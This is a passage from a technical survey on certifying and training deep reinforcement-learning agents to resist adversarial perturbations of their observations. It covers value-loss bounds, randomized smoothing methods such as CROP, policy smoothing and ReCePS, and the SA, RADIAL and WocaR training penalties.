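No policy can lose more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), the gap between the highest and lowest possible values. At γ = 0.99 that gap is 200·R_max, so the bound α·D is vacuous unless D is below about 0.0101. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker cannot change the probability of any event by more than about one percentage point in any state.

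The previous section bounded the total variation distance by c·L·ε, where c is 0.399/σ for a Gaussian policy and 0.354 for softmax scores in the ℓ2 norm. Combining this with the theorem gives a certificate based only on the network's weights:

loss of value ≤ α·c·L·ε

For Hopper, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, σ = 0.5 and L = 1, the distance is at most 0.20 and the bound is about 3,950·R_max, almost 20 times the largest possible loss. The certificate would be informative only if L were below about 0.05.

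Part of the problem is that the bound grows in proportion to D without limit. We can fix this by comparing the attacked and unattacked agents side by side, with their random choices matched so that their actions differ as rarely as possible. At each step where they are in the same state, their actions differ with probability at most D. The two episodes are identical until the first difference, and from then on the loss is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ). Averaging over the time of the first difference gives the ledge formula with p = D. The ledge attains this bound, so no better one is possible from D, γ and R_max alone.

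The table compares the two bounds at γ = 0.99, in multiples of R_max.

| Distance D | Bound from the lemma | Best possible bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 168 |
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 192 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 200 |

Even the best possible bound allows half of the maximum loss at a distance of 0.01. The problem is worse without discounting, because if each action differs with probability 0.01, an episode of 1,000 steps almost certainly contains at least one difference.

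For a policy that always takes its top-scoring action, the distance in each state is either 0 or 1. D is the maximum of these distances over all states, so a single state without a certificate raises the proven upper bound on D to 1, however rarely the agent visits that state. The theorem then allows a loss of 19,802·R_max.

Certificates for single actions can guarantee an episode's total reward if the environment is deterministic, the starting state is fixed and every action in the unattacked episode is certified. An attack within the budget then changes none of the actions, so the reward stays the same. But *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) points out that this argument fails at the first uncertified step. With random transitions, the certificates would also have to cover every state the agent might reach.

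### What the environment does with an error

The theorem does not describe how the environment responds to a wrong action. One mistake on the ledge is permanent, but a wrong move in Pong is usually harmless while the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to return.

This information would enter the derivation as a limit G on the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value in any state. The loss is then at most D·G/(1 − γ). For example, if a mistake never lowers the total reward by more than 2R_max, the loss at D = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 is at most 10·R_max instead of 168·R_max. As with CARRL, however, the proof needs a limit on the true Q-values, which a trained Q-network only estimates.

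When the equations of the environment are known, we can follow the error directly. Consider a system with one state variable x and action u:

x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t

Without control, x grows by 10% at every step. Let the policy be u = −0.6 times the observed x, and let the observation be wrong by some δ_t of at most 0.1. Then

x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t − 0.6δ_t

If x is between −0.12 and 0.12, the next x is at most 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 in absolute value, so the state stays in this interval however long the attack lasts. Control theorists call such a region a positively invariant set. If the policy had not damped the growth, a constant push of 0.06 per step would have moved x from 0 to about 70 in 50 steps.

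*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) looks for positively invariant sets when the policy is a neural network. It uses a verification tool to bound the network's output in terms of its input, then applies robust control theory to the whole loop of policy and environment.

For this to work, the bound has to preserve the direction of the action. In the example, the policy's Lipschitz constant is 0.6. If we knew only that and that the policy outputs 0 at 0, the action could push x away from 0, multiplying it by 1.7 at every step. Starting from x = 1 with correct observations, the bound after ten steps would be about 200, while the true value is about 0.001. Interval bounds on the action have the same weakness. Linear relaxation keeps the action between two linear functions of x, so the term −0.6x can cancel part of 1.1x.

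*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) presents methods of both kinds. One inserts the network's output intervals into the system's equations and takes the worst case for each coordinate separately. The other uses derivatives to capture how the state and the controller's response offset each other. The examples have up to 200 state dimensions.

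These are reachability methods, which start from a set of initial states, compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) turns each step into a convex optimization problem that allows for errors in the measurements and the dynamics. It also splits a large initial set into smaller pieces to tighten the result. Compared with an earlier method, its sets were ten times tighter and took half the time to compute. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, such as those with polynomial dynamics.

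We can turn the sets into a certificate for the return by adding up the lowest possible reward in each set, with the usual discounting. But each set may include states the system cannot reach, and the next set has to cover whatever follows from those states too. Over hundreds of steps, the excess can become very large unless the closed loop damps it.

A Lyapunov function removes the need to follow the system step by step. It acts like a measure of energy that is lowest at the target and decreases along every trajectory. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train a Lyapunov function and a controller together, both as networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound. They require the function to decrease outside a small ball around the target under every disturbance up to a known size, so the state ends up close to the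 target and stays there. They prove this decrease over a whole region using branch and bound, with limits on the second and third derivatives derived from the structure of the Lipschitz networks. They tested the method on six systems, including a cartpole and a two-dimensional quadrotor.

In that paper, the disturbance pushes the true state, while the controller observes it correctly. If the controller is Lipschitz, we can treat an observation error as a disturbance of this kind. With Lipschitz constant L, an observation error of ε changes the action by at most Lε. If a unit change in the action changes the state's velocity by at most M, the error acts like a disturbance of at most MLε. A proof that holds for every disturbance up to that size therefore also holds for the observation attack.

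All these methods need usable equations for the environment. An Atari game has none in a convenient form, and a walking robot's equations change abruptly when a foot touches the ground.

### Smoothing with noise

Randomized smoothing needs neither the equations nor the network's weights. It adds Gaussian noise to the observation before passing it to the policy.

Let f be any function with outputs between 0 and 1, however steep. Its smoothed version g(x) is the average of f(x + z), where the coordinates of z are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves x by a distance d, the distribution of noisy inputs moves by the same distance. The previous section showed that the total variation distance between two such Gaussians is at most 0.399·d/σ. Because f stays between 0 and 1, its average cannot change by more than that total variation distance, so g has a Lipschitz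 constant of at most 0.399/σ in the ℓ2 norm.

For the steep function on which sampled gradients failed earlier, smoothing with σ = 0.1 lowers the Lipschitz constant from 1,000 to at most 4. But the policy also loses any useful detail in its observations that is much finer than the noise.

A sharper bound uses the probability of the event we care about. If the event has probability p under the noise, then after a shift of length d its probability is at least

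Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the worst case, the event occurs exactly when the noisy input falls on one side of a plane perpendicular to the shift. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about distinguishing two distributions. If p = 0.99, the probability is still at least 0.91 after a shift of one standard deviation and at least 0.63 after a shift of two.

### Certifying smoothed actions

CROP, by Wu and colleagues, certifies actions by averaging a DQN's Q-values over many noisy copies of each observation. It then computes a certified radius from the gap between the two highest averages. The formula rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1, so it needs the lowest and highest values that the Q-network can output.

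Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, show how much the certified radius depends on this range. Suppose the two best actions have average Q-values of 3 and −3, with σ = 0.1, 100 samples and 95% confidence. The certified radius is 0.007 if Q-values can lie between −10 and 10, but 0.086 if they always lie between −3.5 and 3.5. CROP estimates the range from sampled episodes. If the true range is wider, the radius may be too large to be a valid certificate.

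Their own agent, S-DQN, counts votes instead. Each noisy copy votes for its top-scoring action, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. If the two leading actions have vote probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

At this radius, the lower limit on the first probability equals the upper limit on the second. The radius no longer depends on the range of the Q-values. With σ = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.128.

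For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues take the median of each action coordinate over the noisy copies. A perturbation of length ε can move this median only between the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the unattacked outputs. If ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The range between them is narrow when the policy's outputs vary little under noise.

Sampling adds computation to every decision, since 100 samples require 100 passes through the network. It also means each certificate holds only with some confidence. In an episode of 1,000 decisions, 95% confidence in each still allows about 50 wrong certificates on average. For 95% confidence in all of them at once, the permitted error probability per decision falls from 0.05 to 0.00005, which requires about 3.3 times as many samples to keep the same margin of error.

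CROP also extends its action certificates to the return. At each step where the attacker could change the action, CROP follows every possible action and searches the resulting tree of episodes for the lowest return. This gives a tighter bound than stopping at the first step that cannot be certified, but the tree can grow exponentially. With 20 uncertified steps and two possible actions at each, the tree has more than a million branches.

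### Smoothing the whole episode

Another option is to smooth the return directly, treating an episode's total reward as a single function of the noise added to all its observations. CROP's global smoothing does this and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the average return.

The argument has a gap if the attacker can adapt. After the first step, the agent's action may reveal something about the noise it received, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. The standard proof requires the noisy observations to follow a Gaussian distribution shifted by a fixed vector, which they no longer do when the perturbation depends on earlier noise. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) note in *ReCePS* that CROP covers only attackers who do not adapt.

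Kumar and colleagues closed this gap with policy smoothing. Their adversary has a single ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode and can use it at any point, based on everything that has happened so far. They proved that randomizing doesn't help the adversary, because some deterministic strategy does at least as much damage.

They then worked backwards from the last step. Once everything earlier is fixed, the noise at that step is an ordinary Gaussian. It is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the length of the perturbation matters. They could therefore move the last perturbation's share of the budget to the step before without weakening the worst case. Repeating this puts the whole budget into one coordinate of the first observation. If the agent reaches some total reward with probability p without an attack, then under any such attack it does so with probability at least

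Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the formula for a single shifted input, with the whole episode's budget in place of d. Unlike the value-loss theorem, it contains no factor of 1/(1 − γ)² and doesn't require any individual action to stay the same.

For rewards that are never negative, the expected return is the area under the curve that gives the probability of the return exceeding each threshold. Applying the formula at every threshold lowers the whole curve, and the area under the lowered curve is a lower bound on the expected return under attack. Kumar and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 10,000 episodes with 95% confidence. The agent needs only one noise sample per observation, so decisions take hardly any longer than without noise. Evaluation takes far more computation, with around a million passes through the network for a Pong round of about 100 steps.

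The number of episodes also limits the budgets the method can certify. Even if the agent wins all 10,000 episodes, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of winning is at least 0.9997. The certified chance then falls to one half when the budget B reaches about 3.4σ.

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on Cartpole, Freeway, Mountain Car and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In Cartpole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than an undefended agent's return under an actual attack. The Pong environment repeats some of the agent's actions at random. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) remark in the first version of the paper that without this randomness, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of moves and ignore its observations.

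The certificate failed to give a useful bound for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. Smoothing does not require the environment's equations, but its certificate has to hold for the worst environment consistent with the observed returns. The formula is exact for a one-step game in which the reward depends on whether one noisy coordinate exceeds a threshold, so a single perturbation can remove the entire reward. In Pong, each point depends only loosely on the one before, so an attacker has to use some of the perturbation budget on every point. The budget needed to lower the average score grows with the square root of the number of points, but the amount of noise the agent can tolerate does not.

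### Reweighting the sampled returns

ReCePS uses the same kind of noise and budget as policy smoothing but calculates the bound differently. Let p be the distribution of unattacked episodes and J the return. ReCePS allows the attacker to replace p with any distribution q within a certain divergence of it, and looks for the q with the lowest average return. The limit on the divergence, ε_D, follows from the perturbation budget and σ. This becomes a problem with only two unknowns, ν > 0 and η:

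maximize ν·(η − E[ f*(η + ε_D − J/ν) ])

Here f* is a function determined by the chosen divergence, and the expectation is over unattacked episodes. Any values of ν and η give a valid bound. Mu and colleagues choose ν and η using 1,000 episodes, then estimate the expectation with 99% confidence from 10,000 new episodes.

They report higher certified returns than policy smoothing as the budget grows, especially in Freeway, though the advantage is smaller with more noise. Calculating a bound took 0.016 seconds per budget in Cartpole, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing. In Freeway, both methods took about 0.03 seconds.

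With unlimited episodes, however, no valid method that uses only the sampled returns can beat policy smoothing. In a one-step game where the reward falls as one coordinate of the noisy observation rises, we can reproduce any distribution of returns by choosing how the reward falls. An attacker who raises that coordinate by B lowers the average return to exactly the policy-smoothing bound. ReCePS would have the same data for this game as for the real one, so it would give both the same bound. Its improvement must therefore come from how it handles a finite number of episodes and reward thresholds, unless some of its bounds are too high.

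ReCePS also covers ℓ1 budgets and attacks that change a limited number of actions. Its printed formula for the ℓ1 case is wrong, because it gives a total variation distance of 0.32 instead of 0 when the budget is zero. Li and colleagues derive the correct expression, 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

### Guarantees for cautious objectives

An average can hide rare disasters. In September 2026, Li and colleagues adapted ReCePS to an objective that penalizes variation in the return:

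(1/β)·log E[exp(βJ)], with β < 0

For small β, this score is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times the variance. An agent that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a mean return of 0.90, but with β = −0.6 its score is 0.87.

They also varied β during training. In Lunar Lander, Cartpole and a machine-maintenance problem, moderately cautious training generally raised the certified bounds, even when they evaluated the ordinary mean. In Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

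The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A machine wears out gradually, a repair costs 2, and a breakdown costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold. Cautious training lowers the threshold, so a badly worn machine is further above it and a small observation error is less likely to prevent the repair. If the threshold is too low, the agent wastes money on repairs.

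The results at large budgets should be read with caution. The Lunar Lander experiments use σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1, or 20 standard deviations. At a budget of 1, the distributions of noisy observations with and without the attack hardly overlap. The one-step game shows that a valid bound then can't be much higher than the lowest return the policy ever gets, and sampling alone cannot establish how low that is.

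Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The lemma of Kumar and colleagues justifies this assumption for ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets. But Li and colleagues state their result for all ℓp norms with finite p, and when p is greater than 2, an attacker can do better by spreading the perturbation over many observations. In the ℓ4 norm, 1,000 equal perturbations use the same budget as one large perturbation, but their combined ℓ2 norm is 5.6 times as large. The experiments use only ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets.

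### The cost of noise and stronger attacks

A valid certificate is of little use if the smoothing noise ruins the agent's ordinary performance. Sun and colleagues added smoothing to already trained DQN agents in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. On a scale where the standard DQN's original return is 1, its average clean return fell to 0.42, and that of an agent trained for robustness with RADIAL fell from 0.93 to 0.31.

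S-DQN recovers most of the loss with a denoiser, a network trained to reconstruct the original observation before passing it to the Q-network. Its training rewards both accurate reconstruction and accurate Q-values. With a standard Q-network, S-DQN had an average clean return of 0.99. For continuous control, S-PPO trains the policy with median smoothing from the start. Both also had higher certified returns than the earlier smoothed agents in the comparison.

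That comparison should be more favourable to policy smoothing. Sun and colleagues describe the earlier methods as adding noise only after training, but Kumar and colleagues also added it during training. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents specifically for a larger certified radius, again with one ℓ2 budget for the whole episode.

Sun and colleagues also found that standard attacks had made smoothed agents look too robust. Ordinary PGD ignores the noise the agent adds when it computes gradients, so they included that noise in their attack's search for a perturbation. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 per step, ordinary PGD lowered S-DQN's return in Freeway from 34 to 32, while the new attack lowered it to 6.6. In RoadRunner, the return fell from 47,480 to 17,740 under ordinary PGD and to 0 under the new attack. For S-PPO, including the noise made no significant difference. Kumar and colleagues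 had earlier found that their smoothed agents did much better under attack than the certificates guaranteed, but could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. The later results make a weak attack a more plausible explanation, at least for agents that choose among discrete actions.

### Budgets per step and per episode

The smoothing methods protect against different adversaries, so their certified budgets are not directly comparable.

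| Method | What it certifies | Budget | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | Each action, or the return | Per step, ℓ2 | Many network passes per decision, or many episodes |
| Policy smoothing | Expected return | Whole episode, ℓ2 | 10,000 episodes, 95% confidence |
| ReCePS | Expected return | Whole episode, ℓ1 or ℓ2; also a number of changed actions | 1,000 + 10,000 episodes, 99% confidence |
| S-DQN and S-PPO | Each action, and a percentile of the return | Per step for actions, whole episode for the return, ℓ2 | Many network passes per decision, plus episodes for the return |
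| Li and colleagues | Risk-averse score of the return | Whole episode, ℓ1 or ℓ2 | Two sets of episodes, 99% confidence |

An ℓ2 budget per step grows by a factor of √1,000 over 1,000 steps, so Hopper's radius of about 0.25 becomes about 7.9 for the whole episode. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of 7.9 in every coordinate, over 100 times the attacker's limit of 0.075. If the observations are normalized to a standard deviation of 1, that much noise would hide almost all the information the agent needs.

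## Training with certified bounds in the loss

An ordinary network rarely gets a useful certificate, because nothing in its training limits its sensitivity or makes that sensitivity easy to bound. We can change this by adding to the loss, at each sampled state, an upper bound on how far any allowed perturbation can move the policy's output. Training then lowers this bound while raising the reward.

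### From a bound to a penalty

For example, under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the action of a linear policy π(s) = w·s changes by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The derivative of this bound is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, so the bound's gradient moves every weight towards zero by the same amount at each step. The reward gradient counteracts this only for weights that help the agent, so the others keep shrinking.

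Interval bounds and linear relaxations of a deep network are also functions of its weights, so automatic differentiation can compute their gradients. The full loss is

reinforcement-learning loss + κ · (upper limit on the change, summed over sampled states)

where κ sets the weight of the penalty. The upper limit includes the looseness of the relaxation as well as the network's real sensitivity. Training therefore also favours networks that are easy to bound, for instance because few of their units are undecided.

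Training usually raises ε gradually. An untrained network has many undecided units at the full ε, so its bound is very loose and the bound's gradient can overwhelm the reward signal. The network can then lower the penalty most easily by outputting the same action everywhere. Starting with a small ε lets the agent learn the task first. Zhang and colleagues raised ε linearly from zero over the first three quarters of PPO training. For DQN, they trained for 1.5 million steps without the penalty, raised ε over the next 4 million, and kept it at its final value for the last 500,000.

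### The state-adversarial regularizers

Zhang and colleagues derived their penalties from the value-loss theorem, which depends on the largest total variation distance across all states. Nobody can compute that maximum in a large environment, so they summed over visited states instead.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) later justified this step in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* by proving that the loss of value is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ)² times the average distance over the states that the unattacked agent visits, with later states discounted. They also corrected the original constant α, and their replacement matches the one derived in the previous section. Because the bound uses an average, one rarely visited state can no longer make it vacuous. But at γ = 0.99, the bound is still vacuous unless the average distance is below 0.01.

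The penalty takes a different form for each algorithm. For PPO, where the policy outputs a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, the penalty at state s is

½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

This is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that a perturbation can cause. For DDPG, which outputs the action directly, the penalty uses the smoothed policy with noise σ:

√(2/π)/σ · max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖₂

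For DQN, let a* be the action chosen at s. The penalty is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

where c is a small positive constant. Once every other action scores at least c below a* throughout the ball, the penalty is constant and stops affecting the weights. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting methods SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

Two methods approximate the maximum over the ball in each formula. The first replaces it with an upper bound from convex relaxation, using a mixture of interval bounds and backward substitution. Interval bounds alone need less computation, but earlier work had found training with them unstable. The second searches for the maximum with gradient steps, using PGD for DQN and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) for PPO and DDPG. SGLD adds noise to the gradient steps and is also used in the MAD attack.

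A search can miss the worst perturbation, so it gives only a lower bound on the penalty. Training against that bound may leave the true maximum large and does nothing to tighten the relaxation. Usually only agents trained with convex relaxation get useful certificates. For Hopper, convex SA-DDPG lowered the certified upper bound on the action's ℓ2 change from 2.61 to 0.05.

Training with certified bounds still gives no useful guarantee on the return. For the convex SA-PPO agent on Hopper, the proven limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages 0.123, compared with 32 for ordinary PPO. A divergence of 0.123 corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.20, which is about 20 times too large for the averaged bound on the return to be informative.

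### Returns with and without an attack

The table gives the PPO agents' returns, first without an attack and then under the strongest of five attacks. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 → 733 | 4,620 → 914 | 5,271 → 884 |
| Attack on 50% of training steps | 174 → 42 | −11 → −12 | 234 → 98 |
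| Attack on 100% of training steps | 6 → 4 | −113 → −115 | 141 → 113 |
| SA-PPO, noisy gradient search | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

The second and third rows show naive adversarial training, which attacks the agent while it learns and otherwise leaves the algorithm unchanged. All three PPO agents trained this way performed very poorly, even without an attack at test time. This is likely because a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data, so an early attack can keep it from reaching states with high rewards. DDPG agents kept more of their clean return but gained little protection. The Hopper agent trained with attacks on half the steps earned 2,694 without an attack at test time and 41 with one, compared with 3,302 and 606 for ordinary DDPG. In Pong, a DQN agent trained this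 way scored 10 instead of 21 when it wasn't attacked, and still lost every point when it was.

Both versions of SA-PPO were much more robust than ordinary PPO, but the version without certificates had the higher return under attack in all three tasks. This may be because the relaxation penalizes sensitivity that the network doesn't have. For DDPG, neither version was consistently better. On an inverted pendulum, SA-DDPG kept the full return of 1,000 with convex relaxation but fell to 423 with noisy search, while on Hopper convex relaxation did worse than noisy search.

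On Atari games, with each pixel allowed to change by at most one brightness level, training with relaxation did at least as well as training with gradient search in every game. In RoadRunner, the SA-DQN agent trained with convex relaxation earned about 44,700 under a PGD attack, compared with 20,400 for the one trained with gradient search. In BankHeist, the returns were 1,232 and 1,006. Gradient search may miss more of the worst perturbations when the observation has thousands of pixels.

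The true worst case can be lower than these attacked returns, as the learned adversary described earlier showed on the convex Hopper agent.

### RADIAL: penalizing harmful changes

The SA penalties penalize a switch to an equally good action as heavily as a switch to a disastrous one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced RADIAL, which accounts for how much worse the other action is. It uses interval bounds to keep training fast, and its loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial one.

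For DQN, the adversarial loss compares the chosen action a with every other action y:

Σ gap(y) · max(0, upper limit of Q(y) − lower limit of Q(a) + ½·gap(y)), summed over y

Here gap(y) is the amount by which Q(a) exceeds Q(y) at the true state, or zero if it doesn't. The second factor measures how far the two actions' score ranges overlap, with a safety margin of half the gap.

Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 1.0 and a lower bound of 0.7. Another action with a Q-value of 0.6 and an upper bound of 0.8 adds 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.12 to the penalty. A nearly equal action, with a Q-value of 0.98 and an upper bound of 1.18, overlaps more but adds only about 0.01. RADIAL bounds the two Q-values separately, which is looser than SA-DQN's bound on their difference, but it concentrates the penalty on switches to actions with much lower Q-values.

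For PPO, RADIAL computes an upper bound on the training loss under attack. PPO makes an action more likely if it did better than the policy's average, and less likely if it did worse. To get the bound, RADIAL computes the PPO loss using the lowest probability that a perturbation could give each better-than-average action and the highest it could give each worse-than-average one.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari agents at a budget of 1/255 and also tested them at larger budgets. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN's return under PGD at 5/255 was 23,820 and SA-DQN's was 3,350, although their clean returns were similar. In Pong at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN still won every point, while SA-DQN lost nearly all.

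The robot results are weaker evidence. On Hopper, RADIAL-PPO scored 3,252 and SA-PPO 3,165 at a perturbation budget of 0.075, but this comparison used only the MAD attack, which had done little damage to SA-PPO in the original experiments. RADIAL also trained for about twice as many steps as the original SA-PPO agents.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" for this type of training, because the training gives no certificate for inputs outside the training data.

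### WocaR: estimating the worst-case value

Small changes in the action can still be dangerous. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. The routes are equally good without an attack, but a slight deviation on the one near the bomb can be fatal. Making the policy smoother doesn't move it to the safer route.

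Their method, WocaR, trains a second value network to estimate the return under the strongest attack. For each recorded step, relaxation gives a set A(s′) that contains every action an attacker could cause in the next state s′. The training target for the second network is

r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

For example, suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99, and three actions in s′ have worst-case values of 10, 4 and 0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96 if the bounds rule out the third action, but it falls to 1 if a looser relaxation cannot rule it out. Loose bounds therefore make the estimate too pessimistic, and Liang and colleagues suggest using tighter relaxations.

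WocaR then trains the policy to favour actions with high values under both estimates. It also keeps an SA penalty but gives it more weight in critical states, where the gap between the best and worst Q-values is large. In Pong, these are states where the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

If the action sets and values were exact, repeating this update would converge to the true worst-case value. If the sets were too large, it would converge to a lower bound on that value. In practice, a neural network learns the values from samples, and for continuous actions a gradient search replaces the exact minimum, so the result is useful for training but is not a certificate.

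WocaR needs no extra experience from the environment. The main alternatives at the time, ATLA and PA-ATLA, alternate between training the agent and training a learned attacker, which needs its own experience. On Walker2d, WocaR-PPO had a 20% higher worst-case return than PA-ATLA with about half the samples and running time. The WocaR agent lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which may mean it had adapted too closely to its training attacker.

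On Atari, Liang and colleagues used the director–actor attack of Sun and colleagues with a budget of 3/255. Under this attack in BankHeist, the return was 754 for WocaR-DQN, 508 for RADIAL-DQN and 489 for SA-DQN. All three had clean returns of about 1,200.

### How the three losses fit together

Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR had repeatedly improved robustness in experiments. Andam and colleagues tried to explain why, using new bounds on the loss of value.

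Their bound for RADIAL has two parts. The first is the expected loss from the attacked actions in states that the unattacked agent visits, which is what RADIAL's loss measures. The second is an SA penalty, which accounts for the possibility that the attack leads the agent into other states. RADIAL's loss leaves out that possibility, so the two penalties complement each other.

Their bound for WocaR explains less. By the performance difference lemma, the term that represents WocaR's loss is exactly the negative of the loss of value. The inequality therefore says

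loss of value ≤ −(loss of value) + 2 · (SA bound)

and moving the first term to the left-hand side gives the SA bound again. WocaR's benefit more plausibly comes from raising the worst-case value itself, which is a different aim from narrowing its distance to the clean value.

Andam and colleagues also propose a way to choose κ, which earlier methods set by trying several values. They maximize the return subject to a constraint on worst-case performance and adjust κ during training. κ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once the policy satisfies it. In one version, the constraint requires each update to improve worst-case performance.

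### What robust training costs

The effect on clean return varies by task. Convex SA-PPO raised it on Humanoid from 5,271 to 6,401, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed the improvement over at least 15 training runs. Convex SA-DQN lowered it on Freeway from 34 to 30. On HalfCheetah, Oikarinen and colleagues measured clean returns of 5,566 for ordinary PPO, 4,724 for RADIAL and 4,175 for SA-PPO. The ordinary agent still had the highest return under the MAD attack up to a budget of 0.075. The robustly trained agents did better only at 0.15, where the ordinary agent's return fell to 1,484 and theirs stayed above 4,000.

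Some of the lost return may have come from memorizing the training levels. In the video game CoinRun, RADIAL lowered the average score on the training levels from 8.3 to 7.1, but agents trained with and without it both scored about 6.7 on the full range of levels.

Nie and colleagues argue that a smoothness penalty can limit what the network is able to represent, especially at large perturbation budgets, and that existing methods perform poorly in video games at budgets above 5/255. A policy that must react to small details cannot ignore every perturbation of the same size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff, noting that a larger κ gives tighter certificates but worse performance. In WocaR, a separate weight controls how much the worst case counts relative to the ordinary return.

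Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, offer a different explanation for lost return. They trained agents directly against a strong adversary, without certified bounds. On Hopper, the clean return fell by 32%, while the lowest attacked return rose from 79 to 1,001. On HalfCheetah, the clean return fell by 72%, while the lowest attacked return rose from −213 to 1,079. In their model, no allowed perturbation changes which action is best, so the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one. They argue that return falls because the adversary creates many poor solutions where gradient training gets stuck. Their method, BARPO, varies the adversary's strength to help training get past them. The model doesn't cover tasks like the earlier grid world, where neighbouring positions can require different actions.

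Bounds also lengthen training. On one graphics card, an ordinary DQN took about 15 hours to train, SA-DQN with gradient search took 40, and convex SA-DQN took 50. Zhang and colleagues say that faster relaxations can reduce this time, and that for small robot policies the simulator often takes longer than the network. RADIAL, which uses interval bounds, trained faster than SA-DQN. On the hardware Liang and colleagues used, SA-DQN took 35 hours, RADIAL-DQN 17 and WocaR-DQN 18.

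### Training on bounds since 2025

No single method has replaced these three. For games with discrete actions, the most direct successor is CAR-DQN, from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025). It trains on the largest error instead of the average one, and solves the inner problem with either PGD or convex relaxation. In RoadRunner, both versions earned more than 49,000 when not attacked. The lowest return under any tested attack was 15,592 with relaxation and 2,574 with PGD. As with SA-DQN, the PGD version certified none of its actions.

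*DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies interval bounds to the Q-values of a radio agent that learns to avoid jamming.

For continuous control, set-based training gives tighter bounds than intervals do. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) passes a zonotope through the policy and then the value network. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, with each vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so it can represent how outputs vary together. The value network's loss penalises both error at the centre and the size of the output set.

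Much of the other work on robot tasks keeps the SA penalty but drops the certificate. *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), a library and benchmark, includes a version of ATLA with the SA penalty and the same budgets for Hopper and Walker2d as in 2020. Its settings list two inner steps for the penalty, which suggests a short gradient search instead of a relaxation.

Other researchers try to reduce the experience needed for training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* compares robust PPO with a robust version of SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. On HalfCheetah, robust SAC needed 1 million environment steps, compared with 5 million for robust PPO, and had a higher clean return (6,350 against 5,613). Its lowest return under attack was worse (2,026 against 2,839).

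Training can also target the smoothing certificates from the previous section. The certified radius of a smoothed return has no differentiable formula, so *CAMP in the Odyssey* replaces it with a radius for each step, the largest perturbation that leaves the best expected return unchanged. This raised certified returns, but the method works only with discrete actions.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies interval bounds to the policy's weights instead of its observations. It computes a region of weights within which the policy provably stays safe on its original task, then trains the agent on a new task while keeping the weights inside that region. As with bounds on observations, these bounds loosen with network depth, which limits the size of the region the method can certify.

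## Policies built to have a small Lipschitz constant

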